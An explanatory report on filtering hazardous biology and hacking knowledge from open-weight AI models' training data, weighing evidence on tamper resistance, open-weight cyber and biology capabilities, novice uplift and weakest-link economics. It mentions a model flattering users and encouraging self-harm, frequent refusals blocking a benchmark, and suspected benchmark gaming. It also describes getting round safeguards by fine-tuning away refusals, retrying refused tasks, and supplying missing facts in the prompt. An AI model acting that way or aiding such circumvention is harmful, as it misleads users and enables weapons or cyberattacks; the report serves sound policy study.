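# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of one AI model when unfiltered open-weight models can already be downloaded

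## What is filtered out of a model, and why do other developers' releases matter?

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents on chosen subjects from an AI model's training text before training begins. Developers usually choose subjects where technical detail could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or attack computer systems. Much of this knowledge also has legitimate uses. For example, a paper on how influenza passes between mammals is useful to vaccine researchers. Developers who filter hope that a model trained without this material won't be able to provide it, however cleverly a user asks.

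Filtering matters most for open-weight models. A language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Filtering appeals to developers who publish their weights because it is one of the few safeguards that a downloader cannot simply switch off. But a downloader who finds a filtered model unhelpful can download a different one.

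### Why publishing the weights changes the problem

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. It could stop offering the file, but every existing copy would still work.

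The usual safeguards also depend on the company hosting the model itself. It can then screen what users type and what the model returns, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home doesn't have to use the screening software, and nobody else sees their requests.

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, which makes it look more promising, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and polite refusals until it declines such requests. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language article by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that users can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts they choose. Users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. According to Casper and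 colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which is extra training after the main run that aims to disrupt a model's handling of one subject. Its tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it can withstand, has so far been poor. Casper and colleagues report that when independent teams attack these methods, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update of the model's weights.

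### How a filter works

Companies rarely describe their filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss mentions filtering the training data for harmful content, especially on biosecurity. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large firms have the resources for public research on filtering but keep their pretraining secret, for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, have disclosed more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

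*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of filtering for language models. It is the research paper behind EleutherAI's article and was a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team began with examples of what it wanted to remove, which it took from WMDP, a benchmark that other researchers published in 2024. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to bioweapons work and 66,360 on general biology. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 papers from the first group and extract scientific terms that are rare in ordinary text. It then had the same model check each term for relevance to biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in general biology. This left 6,178 terms.

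A simple program searched every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them made up 91.58% of the pretraining set and stayed in without further checks. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted material. The team removed documents that scored above a threshold.

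The classifier is there because keywords alone are imprecise. The keyword list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which also appear in harmless research. On one set of test documents, the list caught 98% of the target papers, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target papers. The version that the team calls its strong filter nevertheless skips the classifier and discards every document containing two listed terms. That removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. Much of the removed material was probably harmless biology.

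Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering pipeline, which ran the classifier on both collections, added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model.

### What the filtered models could and could not do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in how their training data was filtered, so the team could attribute any gap between them to the missing documents.

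Researchers measure that gap with a proxy benchmark, a test of related but less sensitive knowledge, because directly testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. The biology part of WMDP is a quiz of about 1,270 questions with four answers each, on topics such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. A known weakness is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while blind guessing should score 25%. The team therefore set aside 405 questions that three other language models could all answer without seeing the question. It also made a second version that hides the list of options and scores each candidate answer separately, by how probable the model rates it, so the model cannot compare the answers.

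On this second version, the strong filter lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is chance. On the cleaned-up multiple-choice version, the score fell only from 43.0% to 35.4%, so the filtered model kept well over half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. The common summary that filtering reduces the model to guessing is therefore true of only one of the two tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining margin reflects tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. General ability hardly changed. The average over four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 56.1% to 55.5%, and a milder filter slightly raised it.

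To test resistance to tampering, the team fine-tuned its models on WMDP's collection of papers on hazardous subjects for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Most earlier studies had tested safeguards against far shorter attacks. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Models protected by "circuit breaking", a leading method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, lost their protection quickly, even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia prose.

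It is less clear how much protection this gives in practice. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes Casper as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstates the result, since scores did rise with further training. The paper is more cautious and acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not a large amount. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. O'Brien and colleagues put more weight on the scarcity of good training text. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they expect material for a real weapon to be even harder to assemble. This seems a reasonable hope, though the papers in the WMDP collection came from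 PubMed, a public index, so the money went on expert selection rather than access. Casper and colleagues leave open whether finding the data would hinder an attacker much.

A later experiment found much less resistance to fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it predicted unseen medical writing as well as an unfiltered model. The largest needed about 100,000 tokens, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had withstood 300 million. The two experiments used different models, subjects and filters, and they also measured different things. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical prose long before it can answer an expert's question. Still, the 300 million figure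 looks like a result about one test and one set of models, not a general property of filtering.

An attacker can also get round filtering without any training, by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous subjects and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking helped until the attacker also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defences the team tried withstood both attacks together. In a footnote, the team played the problem down, arguing that a person who can search for the information could read it directly, so the model would add little uplift (help beyond what the person's other resources already provide). O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument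 in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026).

Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of harm. It seems to work for precise technical facts that occur in a small share of documents, but not for toxic language or a general willingness to go along with harmful requests. When the team tested another group's model, trained on data without toxic and harmful text, it was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and easier to corrupt with a few examples in the prompt.

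### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a similar study in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) targeted text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six ways of recognising it. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on test documents, but running it over an entire training corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job. When they added the larger model as a second check, the filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge at all. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real web pages closely enough. The result shows how hard it is to tell whether a filter works before paying for a training run.

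With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing. *Deep Ignorance* reported results for a strong filter that removed about 42% of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions, so the two results are not far apart, although the questions and models differed. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. They did not test whether fine-tuning the filtered models would restore the knowledge, and left that to future work.

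Both are 2025 results on fairly small models. Anthropic describes the size of its model only as "medium". The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, handled only text and were not trained as chat assistants. Their developers acknowledge that they could not compete with other open models of their size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, provides some evidence that filtering has a larger effect in larger models, but it covers models only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Anthropic has since raised a different concern, that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

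### The wrong comparison for an attacker

Each of these experiments compares a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, which is the right way to measure what filtering does to a model. But a person looking for help with a weapon can choose among all the models available for download, including those from firms in other countries that filter nothing. What matters to them is the best available model, meaning the one that helps most with their task.

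The results in *Deep Ignorance* give a first indication of how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues tested several popular open-weight models of similar size on their cleaned-up versions of the WMDP quiz.

| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% |
| Unfiltered twin | 43% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 65% | 46% |

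Filtering lowered the model's multiple-choice score by 8 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released a year earlier, scored 22 points higher than the unfiltered but otherwise identical model. The team relied on this gap when it decided to publish its models, including the unfiltered one, and noted that they were weaker than open-weight models already available. The gap also means that an attacker who found the filtered model could download Llama instead and, at least on this test, have a more capable model than the unfiltered one.

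## Which capable models can be downloaded without such filtering?

The models in that comparison are very small by the standards of late 2026. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Z.ai, also of Beijing, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and followed it with GLM-5.3 in August. These models, rather than Llama 3.1 8B, are the relevant alternatives for a developer deciding whether to filter a new model.

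There is good evidence that the best downloadable models have the kind of hacking knowledge a filter would remove. Some evidence suggests the same for biology, but there is much less of it. In both fields, outside tests do not directly show what a developer left out of its training data.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are still the most capable. Evaluators usually express their lead in months, by calculating how long before an open-weight model's release a closed model had reached the same score. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

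The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a somewhat longer lag. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

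Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that private tests may be biased against open-weight models, because the people who run them often rely on outside hosting companies, which may serve the models badly. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and saw a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% against GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 42% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

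So four months is probably a low estimate. Even if the true lag is eight months, someone downloading a model in autumn 2026 gets roughly what the leading companies were selling at the start of the year, without the safeguards. But the estimate is an average over many subjects, and filtering targets only a few of them.

### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

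The new figure combines two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other was a simulated break-in to a company network with about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than the headline range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new.

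Neither safeguards nor cost would hinder an attacker much. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers tried again until it complied. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar overall conclusion, placing the model in the range of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 solved none of the longer problems Irregular tested it on. It often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to complete the attack.

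The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights, and described the results in the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 reached the final stage in none of the 41 cases, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.

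On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if told to and given initial access. They call the assessment preliminary, partly because their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

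To measure the closed models' maximum capabilities, the institutes had switched off their outer safeguards, such as the software that blocks dangerous requests, which members of the public can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The difference in useful help between Kimi K3 and a closed model is therefore smaller for an attacker than the scores indicate, and Kimi K3, though weaker, may be more useful for some tasks.

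Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than its strong general scores would suggest, according to The Decoder. This would mean that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of another company's model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so the copied outputs would contain little about it, and Kimi K3 would have learned less. If this is right, Anthropic's safeguards unintentionally filtered Moonshot's training data. But the allegation is unproven, and there are other explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned the model to do well on popular benchmarks, which he calls "benchmaxxing". Deliberate filtering would also produce a similar pattern.

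GLM-5.3 soon replaced Kimi K3 as the strongest downloadable model for hacking. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, having trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

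Capable models with unfiltered cyber knowledge can therefore already be downloaded. The developer of the leading downloadable model deliberately added hacking skill, and a two-week delay does not remove that skill from the weights once they are public. Closed models have since improved, however. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Counting back six or seven months from August puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in early 2026, before those jumps.

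### Biology

UK AISI also warns against applying its figures to other subjects. A developer can train a model heavily on code and security problems without making it better at virology, so biological knowledge has to be tested separately.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the results, citing TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it.

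CAISI's findings on refusals are less stark. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require much the same skills without stating a bad motive. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI's results are compatible with SaferAI's if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, did not sound malicious.

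Refusals matter less for a downloadable model because the user can remove them. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the policy research organisation RAND, said in an interview that her team had tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". She said removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", within the reach of many capable actors. She did not name the models or give scores in the interview, so it is hard to tell how close they are to frontier models.

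A model that answers hazardous questions may still lack the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. CAISI's biology questions don't show whether a model has that knowledge, because CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy. A filtered model that gave a detailed but false laboratory procedure could look just as dangerous on this test as a model that gave the real one. General science tests don't show it either. GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Claude Opus 4.8, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering barely changed their models' general knowledge, so a filtered model could also score well on GPQA.

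The capability results from SaferAI and RAND are therefore the more relevant evidence. Both suggest that GLM-5.2 and models like it can help with biology nearly as well as closed models. Developers probably could not have achieved that while removing everything hazardous. They may have removed some of it, but we could not tell which parts from these results.

### What the developers disclose

The table lists the main downloadable models. "Nothing reported" means the outside assessments and news accounts discussed here mention no statement by the developer about filtering. The developer may still have filtered its data or addressed filtering in its own technical documents.

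| Model and developer | Release | Developer on filtering | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | November 2025 | Nothing reported | Best Chinese model at release, behind leading US models (CAISI) |
| V4-Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | Nothing reported | Level with closed models five months older on short hacking tasks (UK AISI) |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | June 2026 | Nothing reported | Refused no hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests (The Next Web) |
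| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Nothing reported | 32% on ExploitBench; ran its own code on the target in none of 41 cases (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | August 2026 | Nothing reported; trained to find vulnerabilities | Best open-weight model for hacking, 6–7 months behind closed ones (Epoch AI) |

OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss does mention filtering, so a developer of open-weight models can disclose at least this much. According to The Next Web, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a public safety framework and did not reply to TechCrunch's questions. CAISI notes that Z.ai also reported no results of its own on safeguards or hacking.

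This is common among developers of open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation practices that they consider necessary when anyone can download and alter a model. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Outsiders therefore have to infer much from a model's behaviour. They could look for a sharp drop in performance on one subject, but they would have no unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, and the drop could have other causes, as Kimi K3's weakness at exploits illustrates.

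### From test scores to real harm

None of these results establishes how much uplift a person would get. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

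The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

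Only 4 of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for the DNA work.

AI may still have helped, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on several other measures. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which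 the researchers divided the tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The results are therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people or substantially helping them, but probably not with a tenfold benefit.

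The effect was much larger on written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5 times. On one benchmark of long virology answers, people with AI did no better than people without it. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from manual skill, since someone who gets the correct answer from a model can still contaminate the cells.

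The laboratory trial is the best evidence against alarm and deserves more weight than quiz scores, but it cannot settle the question for the models people can download now. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last two weeks or so. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability, and GPT-5.2 came out after the trial ended, so a model free to download in June 2026 was probably stronger than any the participants had. The participants were also novices with four hours of training in using AI. A trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question, and might gain more or less than a beginner. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

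The trial also left out much of what an attack would require. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and no participant had to turn the result into a weapon. Guerra told RAND that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path that includes obtaining materials, testing the agent and releasing it. In August 2026, she said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not yet been crossed, but that capabilities were advancing fast.

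Hacking tests are much closer to real harm because the model can carry out the attack itself, with no laboratory or manual skill. An exploit that works against a real version of V8 in a test can also work against an unpatched browser. The simulated networks are still easier to attack than most real ones. The Last Ones has a deliberate route to the target, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. One success in ten under those conditions is a poor guide to how Kimi K3 would do against a well-defended company, though many organisations also have nobody monitoring their alarms.

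## What does one filtered model change for an attacker who can choose another?

The simplest answer is that filtering one model changes nothing, because the attacker will use an unfiltered one. Supporters of open-weight AI often reason this way about releases in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes their view that bad people will get hold of such models regardless. By this reasoning, even if a filter removed every dangerous fact and no amount of fine-tuning could restore them, an attacker would lose only the time it takes to download another model.

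### What filtering does to the best available model

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measured how much a model helps with one harmful task. No such scale exists, but it makes the reasoning easier to follow. If attackers always take the best available model, the benefit of filtering a new model is the best score on offer when the developer releases it unfiltered, minus the best score on offer when the developer filters it:

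benefit = max(existing best, new model unfiltered) − max(existing best, new model filtered)

The scores in this table are invented.

| Situation | Existing best | New model unfiltered | New model filtered | Benefit of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model is behind its rivals | 70 | 60 | 40 | 70 − 70 = 0 |
| New model is ahead | 70 | 80 | 40 | 80 − 70 = 10 |
| A rival then releases an unfiltered 78 | 78 | 80 | 40 | 80 − 78 = 2 |
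| New model is ahead, but attackers partly undo the filter | 70 | 80 | 75 | 80 − 75 = 5 |

When the new model is behind its rivals, filtering it makes no difference to an attacker who picks the best model. When it is ahead, filtering lowers its score by 40 points but lowers the best score available to attackers by only 10, because they can use the existing model instead. A rival's later release cuts that benefit from 10 points to 2, although the filtered model has not changed. A rival scoring 80 or more would eliminate the benefit.

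It also makes no difference how far the filter pushes the score below 70, so 69 would protect as well as 40. A lower score is useful mainly as a margin against tampering, so the filtered score in the formula should be the highest one that attackers can restore. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which only partly restored the missing knowledge, cost about $200. Downloading a rival's model is free, so restoring the filtered one is worth doing only if the result would beat the rival.

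The benefit of filtering can also be expressed as a delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) does this for the related decision of whether to publish a model's weights at all, measuring the delay separately for each kind of actor. If an unfiltered model scoring 80 appears six months after the filtered one, attackers who choose the best model wait six months for that level of help. Open-weight developers released strong models every month or two in the summer of 2026, so the wait could be short.

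The formula applies to only one task at a time. A model with a mediocre average score may still be the best at one step of an attack, and an attacker can use different models for different steps. A developer whose model trails others on general benchmarks therefore can't conclude that filtering it is pointless.

### Protection as a weakest-link good

Economists usually assume that a shared benefit is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same distinction to computer security, using the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

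If attackers are free to switch models, filtering fits the weakest-link rule, and the public gets only as much protection as the least protected model provides. With protection defined as 100 minus a model's score for hazardous capability, two models that score 70 and 40 provide protection of 30 and 60, so the public gets 30. If the second developer filters harder and raises its model's protection to 90, the public still gets 30.

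A developer whose open-weight models lag behind the most capable ones adds little risk, even if it doesn't filter them. An old, small model such as Llama 3.1 8B hardly affects the overall level of protection, filtered or not, because attackers have better options. The developers who matter are the few whose open-weight models are among the most capable or close to it, such as Z.ai and Moonshot.

Varian's analysis suggests that the level of protection depends on the participant with the least to gain relative to the burden of contributing, since nobody benefits from doing more than that participant does. When that burden differs between participants, adding more of them tends to make the system less reliable, because each newcomer may have the least reason to contribute. The essay on tamper resistance describes this as a "single-defector" problem and raises the question of what would make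 open-weight developers everywhere adopt even a very good safeguard.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful, arguing that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary shared goods because nobody can rely on someone else to make up for their own neglect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found support for this in experiments where participants contributed in turn. But this only helps if every participant wants the shared good enough to contribute to it. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, also show that the weakest-link rule allows many stable outcomes. Any equal level of effort can persist, from zero up to the most that the least willing participant would choose, because nobody gains by changing their effort alone. Widespread filtering and no filtering could therefore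 both be stable.

Cornes and Hartley also analyse "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count. One simple version of their formula is the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to low values. If two developers provide protection of 20 and 60, the public gets 30. Raising the weaker developer from 20 to 40 brings the public's protection to 48. Raising the stronger one from 60 to 80 instead brings it only to 32, though under the strict weakest-link rule that increase would add nothing.

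The weaker-link version is probably closer to the truth, because some attackers will not switch to an unfiltered model. In that version, the least protected model matters most, but protections on other models still count. We don't know how many attackers will not switch, or whether they include those who could do serious damage.

### Who would not simply switch

Filtering a popular model can still reduce the help someone gets if they use that model because it is already on their computer. In the first row of the table, filtering had no benefit because a model scoring 70 already existed. If this person never looks for that model, filtering lowers the help they get from 60 to 40.

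The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. It says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards on open-weight models, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. But removing a safeguard takes more skill than downloading a different model, so probably fewer people would fail to switch models than would fail to remove safeguards.

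Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Relying on the default model is most plausible for someone acting alone and on impulse, and much less plausible for a group that plans for months, since only one member needs to compare models, and only once.

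#### Recognising the better model

An attacker can only choose the best model if they can tell which one it is. This is fairly easy for hacking, because the attacker can test whether an exploit works and try several models in an afternoon. In biology, an error in a confident answer may show up only after weeks in the laboratory. A novice may not notice that a filtered model lacks the relevant knowledge, especially if it produces a made-up answer.

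Open-weight models often give wrong answers, with or without filtering. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, without web access, answered 17% of the questions on a general fact test correctly and 78% incorrectly. A filter could therefore waste a novice's time even when better models exist. An experienced biologist would be more likely to spot the errors and look elsewhere. But a novice can also ask several models the same question, and disagreement between their answers would be a warning. Nobody appears to have measured how often people with harmful aims would do this.

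#### Hardware and hosting

The strongest downloadable models are too large for most people to run at home. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. With the same compression, it would need about 20 of those processors just to hold its weights.

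Someone with only an ordinary computer is therefore limited to models that fit on it, and the best of these may be much weaker than Kimi K3. Filtering a leading small model could matter to this person even when much stronger large models are available. The benefit may still be modest because small models contain less knowledge before any filtering. On the same fact test, gpt-oss-20b answered only 7% of questions correctly.

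An attacker who lacks the hardware to run a large model can rent processors or pay a hosting company to run it, and UK AISI's figures for hacking attempts show that this can cost very little. But a hosting company may keep records or screen requests, which makes it harder to keep the work secret. Hardware therefore mainly limits people who have little money and insist on running everything themselves. It does not limit a state programme or a well-funded group, and a less cautious attacker may accept the risk of using a host.

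#### Models built on other models

Many people use a derivative rather than an original model, meaning a version that someone else has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers, points out that versions with the refusals removed are freely available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Users don't need to know how to remove the refusals themselves.

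Filtering has an advantage over refusal training. If somebody strips the refusals from a filtered model, the new version still lacks the filtered-out knowledge, and so does any model built on it. Filtering a popular base model could therefore affect many derivatives, including ones made for misuse.

Criminals use uncensored derivatives of open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found them in hundreds of malicious applications, including services that generate malicious code. People on underground forums were also sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal models. This suggests that criminals choose models partly for price and convenience, and don't always pick the most capable one. But these were mostly everyday crimes, and the evidence doesn't show which model someone would choose to help build a biological weapon.

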